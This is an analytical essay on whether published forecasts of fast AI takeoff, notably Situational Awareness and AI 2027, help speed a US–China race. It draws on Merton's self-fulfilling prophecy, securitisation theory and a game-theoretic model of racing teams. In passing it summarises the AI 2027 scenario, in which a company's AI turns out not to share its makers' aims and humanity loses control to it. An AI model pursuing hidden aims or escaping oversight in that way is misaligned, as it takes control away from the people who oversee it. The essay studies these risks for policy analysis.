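# Self-fulfilling forecasts of fast AI takeoff: whether predicting an intelligence explosion speeds up the race toward it

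## What fast-takeoff forecasts say and how a forecast can change its outcome

Forecasts of fast AI takeoff predict that artificial intelligence (AI) will go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it within months or a few years. Since 2024, two long essays have brought such predictions to readers well outside AI research. Both place the decisive events around 2027 and describe a contest between the United States and China to get there first. If these forecasts persuade readers in governments, investment firms and AI companies that a decisive technology is close, those readers may hurry to build it before anyone else does, which may bring it closer. They may instead become alarmed and hold back, which would delay takeoff or prevent it.

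In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity could also design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could then design better ones again, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The term now refers to a period in which AI progress accelerates because AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Takeoff is the transition from AI near the level of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, to superintelligence, which is far more capable than humans in almost every domain. A fast takeoff takes months or a few years.

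The faster the takeoff, the more a lead matters. Suppose one country is six months ahead of another. In a twenty-year takeoff, the leader is never much more capable than its rival, but in a one-year takeoff, it finishes when the rival is only halfway through. The leader might then have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Anyone who expects this has a reason to race, which means speeding up and accepting more risk for fear that the other side will finish first.

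### Two forecasts and their dates

In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast AI progress by extrapolating from past trends. He had earlier worked at OpenAI, on a team that studied how to control AI more capable than its makers. He compared GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, to a preschooler, and GPT-4, which came four years later, to a smart high-school student. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's notice of a talk he gave there, also titled *Situational Awareness* (2024), computing power grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, and the efficiency of algorithms grows by about as much again. Combined, that is about a tenfold increase each year, or 10,000-fold over four years. He expected further gains from "unhobbling", his word for the changes that turn a chatbot into an agent able to carry out tasks. If these trends continued, a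 second jump of the same size would arrive by 2027, and he called AGI by that year "strikingly plausible".

Aschenbrenner then argued that AGI would lead to superintelligence. Once AI systems can do AI research, a company can set hundreds of millions of copies to work on it, and he thought they could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. At half an order of magnitude a year, a decade of progress is a factor of 100,000. He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, regarded China as a serious contender, and predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Two months later, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny.

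*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) presents the prediction as a story with dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which produced it. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its own AI systems to speed up its research. In The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kokotajlo lists the milestones: a superhuman coder early in 2027, a superhuman AI researcher by the middle of that year, a superintelligent AI researcher around the turn of 2028, and artificial superintelligence soon afterwards. The intervals are short because the systems that reach one milestone do the work towards the next.

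A Chinese company trails OpenBrain by about six months, and the Chinese government pools the country's AI projects to catch up. OpenBrain then finds signs that its newest system does not share its makers' aims. The story has two endings from this point. In one, the company keeps going out of fear of China, and humanity loses control to the AI. In the other, the company slows down, rebuilds its systems under closer supervision and keeps control of them.

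The year in the title of *AI 2027* was earlier than the authors' central estimates at publication, so a reader who remembered only the title came away with a more alarming forecast than the one they held. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland recalled that when they began writing, the timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought arrival was as likely as not. That median had slipped to 2028 by publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In that post, co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were later.

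### How the authors have moved their dates

The authors first moved their dates later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), their revised model of December 2025, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had. Much of the change came from their new assumption that AI would speed up AI research less before coding is fully automated. Several newspapers reported this as a retreat, and the authors complained in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the coverage contained substantial errors.

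In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has reached this milestone when it would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August the AI Futures Project explained a simpler way to reach such a date. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that the excess over normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speedup. Growing the excess from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date in the spring of 2028. The estimate is no more reliable than its inputs, which came largely from surveys of Anthropic's employees and the judgement of a few researchers.

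In the same update, the authors compared the scenario with events and found that events were moving at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. One miss concerned the race itself, as the scenario has China's leaders consolidating the national AI effort in mid-2026 and the authors saw no sign that this had happened. Some of them had previously allowed for deliberate slowdowns in their dates and others had not, but from August all dates were conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible.

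The largest revision followed in November. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reported on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in previous years, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the 2025 scenario. Under their August model, the probability of such a speedup by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the group. METR's figure was directly relevant to their estimate of early speedup, which they had lowered in December 2025.

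All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Once this milestone is reached, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI that could automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Simple extrapolations of different indicators gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028 for the AI researcher. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate. They called their analysis of where the old model had gone wrong highly preliminary.

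Outsiders cannot check the measurement that moved these dates most. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence from METR's report as proprietary. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the revision was in the right direction but too large. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputed the direction too. Citing internal data from OpenAI and Google, he argued that the tasks AI completes in real work are far shorter than the scenario projects, and that the gap is widening. Naam's data come from ordinary work inside two companies and METR's estimate comes from test scores at a third, so they could both be accurate. But they would still support different conclusions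 about how near takeoff is, because the forecast depends on AI doing messy research as well as clearly specified tasks.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

The forecasts so far treat the date of takeoff as something to discover, as an astronomer works out when a comet will return. Merton (1948) used the same comparison in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* to argue that only in human affairs does a public prediction become part of the situation it describes. A prediction about Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. For his example, Merton imagined a sound bank in 1932. A false rumour spreads that it is insolvent, and the bank fails because enough depositors believe the rumour and withdraw their money.

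Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs 2011), a handbook survey, starts from the same definition. A forecast of AI takeoff is therefore self-fulfilling only if it comes true because it was published and people believed it, and would otherwise have been false. A forecast of takeoff in 2027 is correct but not self-fulfilling if takeoff would have happened that year anyway.

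Another of Merton's examples is closer to an AI race. Two nations come to believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to produce it. Scholars of international relations call this mechanism a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe, and the rival responds in kind. In a footnote, Merton set aside the opposite type, a forecast that proves false because people act on it. He called this a "suicidal prophecy", though the usual name today is a self-defeating forecast.

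Two papers from 1954 showed that a public forecast can be accurate even if people react to it. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani considered public forecasts of prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Herbert Simon considered published polls that sway voters in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*. Both papers assume that the forecaster knows how people will react. They show that if the outcome is a continuous function of the forecast, and the forecast and outcome stay within the same limits, at least one forecast will be accurate when published.

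A published forecast can change the date of takeoff and still be correct. Let f be the forecast, in years from now, and let T(f) be the number of years until takeoff once people have reacted to it. Suppose that both must lie between 0 and 30. At f = 0, takeoff cannot come earlier than forecast, so T(f) − f is at least zero. At f = 30, it cannot come later, so T(f) − f is at most zero. If T is continuous, the difference must equal zero for some f, and that forecast will be correct after people react to it. There may be several such forecasts, and none of them has to predict a welcome outcome.

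Invented numbers show how much depends on the way readers react. Suppose first that takeoff would come in 10 years if nobody published anything, and that each year by which a forecast undercuts 10 brings takeoff forward by 0.3 years, through extra money and effort. For forecasts of up to 10 years,

T(f) = 10 − 0.3 × (10 − f).

A forecast of 3 years gives a takeoff time of 10 − 0.3 × 7 = 7.9 years. Takeoff comes 2.1 years sooner than it would have without the forecast, but 4.9 years later than predicted. This is a hastening forecast, meaning that its publication brings takeoff forward whether or not the predicted date proves right. No forecast below 10 can fulfil itself here, because T(f) = f has only the solution f = 10. For a forecast of 3 to fulfil itself, readers would have to bring takeoff forward by a full year for every year the forecast falls below 10. Critics who point out in year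 4 that the predicted date has passed would be right that the forecast was inaccurate, but they could still overlook that it sped up takeoff.

Suppose instead that readers react only when a forecast is short enough. A forecast of 5 years or less frightens a government into a crash programme, which produces takeoff in 4 years, while after any longer forecast takeoff still comes in 10. A forecast of 4 or 10 years would then come true. The forecast of 4 is like the rumour in Merton's bank run, because it would have been false if people had not believed it. Accurate forecasts exist here even though the outcome jumps at the threshold, since continuity guarantees an accurate forecast but is not necessary for one. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer 4 or 10, although the choice determines which of the two outcomes happens.

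The result changes again if people react the opposite way. A forecast of 5 years or less now leads to restraint, and takeoff comes in 15 years. A later forecast causes no alarm, so companies keep racing and takeoff comes in 4. No public forecast is accurate, because takeoff comes in either 4 or 15 years and forecasting one produces the other. The theorem doesn't apply because the outcome drops abruptly from 15 years to 4 as the forecast passes 5. If people reacted gradually, so that the outcome fell in a straight line from 15 years at a forecast of 4 to 4 years at a forecast of 6, a forecast of about 5.7 years would be accurate.

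A forecaster can also state a condition, as the AI Futures Project has done since August 2026, so that restraint cannot refute the forecast. For example, "Takeoff in 4 years if nobody holds back" remains true if people do hold back and takeoff comes in 15. But the condition does little to limit the forecast's influence, since readers may overlook it and react only to the date.

### From publication to a faster takeoff

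A forecast speeds up takeoff only through a chain of events. First, it has to be published and reach decision-makers, directly or through others. Second, it has to change what they believe. An official who already expected AGI by 2027 because of briefings from AI companies learns nothing new from an essay that gives the same year. Third, the new belief has to lead them to do something they would not otherwise have done, such as increase a budget or loosen a rule. Some scholars look for securitisation at this stage, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival and so moving it from ordinary politics into the hands of the security state. Fourth, a rival has to notice the action and respond by speeding up its own effort. Finally, the extra effort on both sides has to produce a faster takeoff, which may not happen if a shortage of chips, electricity or ideas limits what more money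 can achieve.

The chain can stop at any of these points, and at two of them the effect can reverse. A government that believes takeoff is near may regulate AI instead of subsidising it, and a rival may respond to restraint by slowing down too. In the first numerical example, the figure of 0.3 represents the combined effect of everything that happens after publication. The dispute over whether these forecasts feed a race is about the size and sign of that figure. It is zero if readers do nothing they would not have done anyway, and negative if the forecast delays takeoff.

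A fast takeoff in 2027 or 2028 would not settle whether forecasting it had helped cause it. Aschenbrenner extrapolated from growth in computing power and algorithms that had already been under way for years. If that growth leads to takeoff, it explains both why he made the forecast and why it came true, and his essay need not have contributed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* uses an election to draw the same distinction. Whether the economy will decline if the Democrats win is a different question from whether their victory would cause the decline, since a weakening economy might itself help them win.

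Events also change forecasts. Lifland and colleagues brought their dates forward in November 2026 because METR had measured an acceleration already under way, so the new dates cannot have caused it. Their earlier publications might have, but we can't tell from the measurement. It is similarly hard to tell whether either essay has influenced the race, because both predict one. An American government AGI project in 2027 would confirm Aschenbrenner's forecast whether or not his essay had persuaded officials to start it.

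Merton warned that the prophet will cite the course of events as proof that he was right from the beginning. A critic can make the opposite mistake and cite the same events as proof that the prophet caused them. Merton could blame the rumour for his bank's failure because he invented the bank and stipulated that it was solvent beforehand. Nobody knows when takeoff would have come if neither essay had appeared, so evidence of their effect has to come from the individual steps between forecast and takeoff. One check is whether a programme already had its budget before the forecast that its sponsors later cited.

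## The view that race forecasts help to create the race

Some critics hold that people who keep predicting an AI race are helping to start it. They argue that officials and executives who expect a contest for a decisive technology begin to act like contestants, which gives their rivals a real contest to respond to. The worry predates the forecasts of 2024 and 2025. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh considered the risks of describing AI development as a race as well as the risks of an actual race. These risks included cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They acknowledged that the talk partly reflected real changes, since research groups were competing for scarce talent and China had announced its aim of global leadership in AI.

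Talk of an AI race can do harm even if no rival is racing, because a legislator might still drop a safety rule for fear that China will overtake. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), an evaluation of ethics guidelines, similarly argues that an AI race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", lowers the chances of precautions and cooperation. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* (2026) quotes Verity Harding, the first global head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, warning that heads of government who believe they are in a life-or-death race "will react accordingly".

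### Performative forecasts and securitisation

A statement is performative if making it helps to bring about what it describes. When the chair of a meeting says that the meeting is open, those words open it. A forecast works less directly, because it has an effect only if readers respond to it. In 2024, a critic called Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* performative rather than descriptive. Aschenbrenner claimed to report how governments would come to see AI, but the critic thought he was persuading them to see it that way.

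The critic was using the theory of securitisation, which Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde set out in 1998. According to the theory, something becomes a security issue only when someone with authority declares that a thing worth protecting, usually the state, faces a threat to its survival, and the relevant audience agrees. Extraordinary measures then become legitimate. In the critic's example, smoke from a foreign power station kills ten people a year across the border, and a foreign missile kills five. Few people would think of bombing the power station, but bombing the missile site could seem a normal response.

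A forecast's effect on the race depends largely on what the speaker wants to protect. If it is the United States, the danger is that China builds superintelligence first, and the remedy is to go faster. If it is humanity, the danger is superintelligence itself, and both countries could reduce it by holding back. The critic counted 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's text and six of "humanity", and complained that he dismissed a pause without arguing against it. Someone could predict the same date for AGI with either aim, so on this view Aschenbrenner contributed to the race mainly by casting China as the threat.

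The critic also gave a reason why the essay might bring takeoff forward. If AGI costs so much that only a government can pay for it, no one can build it until a government is persuaded that national survival depends on it. Aschenbrenner's persuasion would make that happen sooner. But American AI companies were together already investing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2025, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke noted in The Wire China, so AGI may not need government funding. The critic's word count also shows only how Aschenbrenner framed the threat. In the theory, an issue becomes a security issue only when the audience accepts that framing, and the count can't show that any official did.

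### The race as a dangerous fiction

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in his paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. The fiction is the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article by one of his co-authors on another study. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the story is dangerous partly because it could be self-fulfilling.

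He calls it plausible that AI will reach a point beyond which the leader can keep or widen its lead indefinitely. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) quote him on this assumption behind the strongest version of the race story, and on another, that AI can speed up AI research. His main objection is that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI", as he and Loke wrote. They wrote that the real race is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also concluded that China did not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence, and urged the United States not to provoke it into doing so.

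If they are right about China, this is close to Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Americans falsely believe that China is racing and speed up, and China speeds up in response, which makes the belief true. The race would then be real, so any judgement about whether China is racing holds only for the time when it was made. A Chinese response would not guarantee a faster takeoff, because American companies that are already racing one another may not be able to go much faster when a foreign rival joins.

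### From belief to apparent inevitability

Forecasts can create a race in this way only if readers believe them, believers gain by acting early, other people act in anticipation, and each move makes the next look unavoidable.

Readers who hold this belief expect a fast takeoff, and they expect the leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage from it and to keep control of its own AI. Amadori and colleagues call this combination the "dominance doctrine". In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo describes a simpler form, in which whoever first reaches something like AGI wins. He thinks this view has taken hold among policymakers and most think tanks in Washington.

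Whether believers gain by acting early depends on what they want and what they expect their rival to do. Suppose two governments must each either race or hold back. Each values the outcomes at 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. If a government thinks its rival will race with probability p, racing is worth 3(1 − p) + p, or 3 − 2p, and holding back is worth 4(1 − p). Racing is better when p exceeds one half, so a forecast that raises p from 40% to 60% moves the government from holding back to racing. The rival can work this out, which gives it more reason to race too.

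Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 5 − 4p and holding back 4 − 4p, so racing is better by one point whatever the rival does. Both governments would race with or without a forecast. A fast-takeoff forecast can raise p by leading readers to expect a rival to race, and it can raise the value of racing alone by leading them to expect the winner to dominate the world.

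People may also be racing by mistake. The research group AI Impacts points out that even if many people are building AI very fast, it does not follow that speed is the best strategy for their own interests. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks what the winner would do with a lead of a year or two before China caught up, and suggests that the winner may have created the race it claimed to be avoiding. A critique of the race metaphor in the legal publication Lawfare adds that AI has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy one another's advances. Someone who expects a fast takeoff would reply that the intelligence explosion is the finish line, and that a lead of months is enough if it comes at that moment. Gwern and the Lawfare critique therefore dispute the forecast as well as the wisdom of racing.

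*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (2025), by the policy writer Anton Leicht, explains how expecting security agencies to take over AI can help bring it about. It responds to *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which the AI safety advocate Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI assumed that these agencies would soon play a leading part in AI. Leicht treats securitisation as a matter of degree, on a scale with the Manhattan Project at one end and microelectronics near the other. AI moves towards the Manhattan Project end whenever security agencies take over decisions about it from civilians and companies.

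When prominent people describe this shift as certain, others prepare for it. They see AI companies and leading policy organisations talking about security and recast their own proposals to fit. Leicht considers this sensible for each of them, but by spending money and drafting policy for an AI sector led by security agencies, they all gradually help to create one.

As they do so, the debate moves from whether security agencies should take over to how. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, describes a similar "common sense" that makes AI's present course appear inevitable. AI Impacts warns that people who assume their rivals are fully committed to winning give up on coordinating with them.

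*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes how such expectations lead to construction, using the example of Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure project whose backers cite the need to stay competitive. Leicht uses the same project as evidence against securitisation, because President Trump spoke almost entirely about civilian risks and benefits when he presented it. Both can be right, since expectations of AGI may attract investment without bringing in the security agencies.

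### Who gains from predicting securitisation

Leicht suspects that some people predict securitisation because they would benefit from it. Leading AI developers would gain protection from competitors, since a start-up would struggle to displace a company with close government ties and expensive security. Firms that sell AI to the military would gain contracts, and their investors like to hear that more are coming. Scale AI had recently won a major defence contract when Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. Safety advocates would gain a hearing from Republicans, who Leicht thinks have little interest in regulating a commercial product but might agree that a strategic capability has to be safe and reliable.

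More sympathetically, he also suggests that some people may predict a government takeover as a vivid way to say that AI will matter a great deal. Their listeners then find it harder to tell how involved governments really are.

Transformer gives an early example of a developer using the race this way. According to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The episode supports Leicht's account of the motive, but it also shows that officials can reject such a claim.

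Developers have also cited the race to argue against government intervention. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful AI models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the opponents' website. A company can therefore benefit from talk of a race even if it would prefer that the state not run AI development.

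These interests do not make the prediction false. Leicht's stronger evidence is that securitisation was far from certain when he wrote. The Pentagon's AI contracts were a tiny part of its budget, private investors were already funding AI progress, and many people in the governing coalition opposed costly government intervention. Computers and the internet had also become strategically important while remaining mostly in private hands. He conceded that an external shock could outweigh these factors.

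Leicht also thought that securitisation could damage American AI by restricting competition and driving away venture capital. A self-fulfilling forecast of securitisation might therefore delay takeoff, whereas Aschenbrenner's 2024 critic expected government money to speed it up. Both could be right, because public money speeds up AI if it adds to private investment but may slow it down if investors leave when the government gets involved.

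### A model of teams that race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of competing AI teams. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

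A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. At μ = 2, the largest possible capability gap between teams is twice what a team gains by abandoning all precautions.

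Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. At equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

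s = μ/(en),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, safety is one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. A third team raises it to 67%.

The surprising result concerns information. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
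| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. If all capabilities are public, the leader takes more risks when the second team is close behind, because the leader's safety level is its capability lead over that team divided by e. Knowing every team's capability is therefore more dangerous than knowing only one's own in the second row and less dangerous in the third. In every row, the danger is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own.

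This result does not apply directly to takeoff forecasts, because the teams in the model learn who is capable, whereas readers of a forecast learn mainly how near the goal is supposed to be. However, Armstrong and colleagues remark in a footnote that real AI researchers know their own resources but not how hard AI is, so they are effectively ignorant of their own capability. A company that believed Aschenbrenner's extrapolation could estimate how far its own computing power would take it. Its situation would then be closer to the table's second column than to its first, and the danger would rise.

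Forecasts can also change enmity. A government might accept a rival winning the race for an ordinary technology, but not for one it expects to let the winner dominate the world. If enmity (e) rises from 0.5 to 1 while μ stays at 1, the risk of disaster for two teams that know nothing about capabilities rises from zero to 50%.

Some forecasts include information about who leads. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese company is only about six months behind. In the model, a leader who believes this has reason to take fewer precautions, and one who learns that China is further back can take more. If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right that China is not racing to AGI, telling American companies so should make them more careful.

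The model cannot show that a forecast starts a race, because all its teams are already competing. Cutting corners presumably brings AI sooner, since that is how one team overtakes another, but the model has no dates, so it cannot be used to estimate how much sooner. It therefore supports the claim that beliefs can make a race more dangerous better than it supports the claim that they bring takeoff forward.

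### Whether readers believe the forecast

The US Vice President has said that he read *AI 2027*, according to Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*. The forecast therefore reached a powerful reader, but he may not have believed it. A writer on Chinese technology for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, recalls understanding Silicon Valley's views better after learning the term "decisive strategic advantage", but remains sceptical that AI will provide such an advantage.

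Some officials reject the forecast but still talk about a race. Transformer quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the administration's AI chief, described winning the race as getting the world to use American technology. Transformer also traces American fears of losing an AI race to China back to 2017, seven years before *Situational Awareness*. People can therefore talk about a race without believing in a fast takeoff, which makes it harder to attribute any particular policy to the forecasts.

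Even readers who accept the predicted speed may have no reason to race. In the classification by Amadori and colleagues, people who expect superintelligence to escape human control largely agree with the dominance doctrine about how fast AI will improve. But if nobody can control superintelligence, building it first gives no country an advantage. Other readers expect AI to do much of the work people now do without making any country all-powerful. They may want their country to sell more AI, but they have little reason to risk a disaster for a few months' lead.

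But a forecast can influence officials who think it is probably wrong. Suppose an official gives Aschenbrenner a 10% chance of being right, and thinks that losing the race would then be a hundred times as bad as spending the money on a government AI programme. If the programme would prevent the loss, its expected benefit is ten times its cost. Critics of race forecasts therefore need to show that the forecast made officials take the possibility more seriously than they otherwise would have, but not that it convinced them.

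### Predicting a race without recommending one

Aschenbrenner predicted a race and urged the United States to win it. Transformer notes that he called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy capacity to beat China. By contrast, in *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the race in Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027* as "predicted, not endorsed", and in one of the story's two endings continuing to race leads to disaster.

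However, a prediction can cause a race even if its authors neither recommended nor intended one. In Merton's example, two nations arm because they expect war, and nobody has to argue that war would be good. An American official could accept the prediction in *AI 2027* that China will be six months behind, ignore the rest of the story and conclude that the United States must speed up.

The distinction matters more for what forecasters should change. If Aschenbrenner's influence came from his call to win the race, he could have left out the call and kept his forecast dates. If it came from his picture of a determined Chinese rival, leaving out the call would not have helped much, and Kokotajlo and colleagues ran a similar risk. Leicht advises people who oppose rapid securitisation to stop treating it as inevitable. *AI 2027* partly does this, because the company in it can choose to slow down.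 But China is already racing to catch up by then, so neither of the two paths the scenario shows avoids a race.

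## The view that the race has other causes and should be forecast openly

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo both think that AI companies and governments would compete even without their forecasts, because the technology is valuable and because companies and states are rivals. Both have also tried to share their forecasts outside the AI companies so that other people could prepare. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a forecast with too little influence to encourage a race might also have too little to get anyone to prepare.

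### Competition without the essays

Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how much a technological lead matters. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, yet the American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He attributed the victory to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, he argued, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, and in a rapid intelligence explosion a few months might be enough. Any government that reached this conclusion would have a reason to compete, regardless of who had pointed it out.

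Aschenbrenner expected governments to notice, without being prompted by an essay, when AI began to automate software engineering and companies started to build trillion-dollar computing clusters. He thought these signs would rouse Beijing as well as Washington. He did not claim that China was already making an all-out effort. He compared it to Google in late 2022, which seemed far behind when ChatGPT appeared but was competing hard a year and a half later. His picture of China in 2024 was therefore close to the one Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke drew later, but they disagree with him about whether China would start racing if Americans stopped talking about a race. Aschenbrenner admitted that Beijing might stifle AI with regulation instead, but he would not count on it.

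Kokotajlo makes a similar case about companies. In an interview with Jasmine Sun, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), he worried that AI companies would use *AI 2027* to raise money and go faster, and would cite China or a careless competitor as a reason to cut corners on safety. But he thought they would only be rationalising what they already wanted to do, and would find another justification without his scenario. Investors may not need the scenario either. When Leicht objected that AI companies would have to deploy successful products to keep attracting money, Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that private demonstrations would be enough for the year or so they expected an intelligence explosion to take.

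When Kokotajlo and colleagues published their forecast, they noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. If Kokotajlo had kept quiet, investors and officials would still have heard from these executives, who had products to sell, that AGI was close.

All this makes it likely that some race would have occurred without either essay, but it doesn't settle when the race would have started or how intense it would have become. If visible capabilities would have prompted the American government to start racing in 2028, and an essay prompts it to start in 2026, the essay has added two years to the race.

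Aschenbrenner's own argument depends on a forecast changing when governments act. According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he warned that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. A government that waited for unmistakable capabilities would act too late to prevent that. His essay could help only by making officials act sooner, so he cannot also claim that it had no effect on timing. Because the essay was public, it could also prompt Beijing to act sooner.

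Governments have also responded less predictably than Aschenbrenner expected. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his predictions, rates them as more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. It notes that commercial deals and looser export controls depart from the security response he forecast. This weakens both the claim that governments race automatically once AI becomes powerful enough and the claim that his essay made them race.

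*Against Aschenbrenner*, which calls his essay performative, argues that the response to a valuable technology depends on which story people accept. It draws on Nathan Sears (2023), who asked why states had failed to eliminate plausible existential threats in the twentieth century and concluded that narratives about national security had prevailed over narratives about the security of humanity. If Sears is right, a valuable technology does not have to produce a race. But national security narratives may prevail because states are rivals, and that rivalry would exist whatever anyone wrote.

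### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner defended a fast American effort partly for safety reasons. He considered a close race the most dangerous situation, because each side would rush through the intelligence explosion and abandon caution for fear of the other. He argued that a "healthy lead" would give the democracies a margin for error. He also thought that only American leadership could realistically produce an international regime against the spread of superintelligence.

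He expected the better algorithms of Western labs to help them as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger would. By his figures, computing power alone grows about tenfold every two years, so this advantage amounts to a lead of two to four years. China could erase that lead by stealing the algorithms. If it stole a finished automated AI researcher and took fewer precautions, it might reach superintelligence first.

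Whether going faster buys any safety depends on how the rival reacts. Suppose the United States is 12 months from superintelligence and China is 18. The United States can spend up to six months on safety without falling behind. If it brings its own date forward by x months, and China responds by bringing its date forward by y months, the lead becomes

(18 − y) − (12 − x) = 6 + x − y.

If the United States gains four months and China does not react, the American lead grows to ten months. If China responds by gaining six months, the lead shrinks to four, which leaves the United States less time for safety than it had before speeding up. China's reaction may also change the date of takeoff, because a leader that spends its whole lead on safety finishes when its rival would have finished. In that case, superintelligence arrives after 18 months if China does not react, regardless of how much the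 United States sped up, and after 12 months if China gains six.

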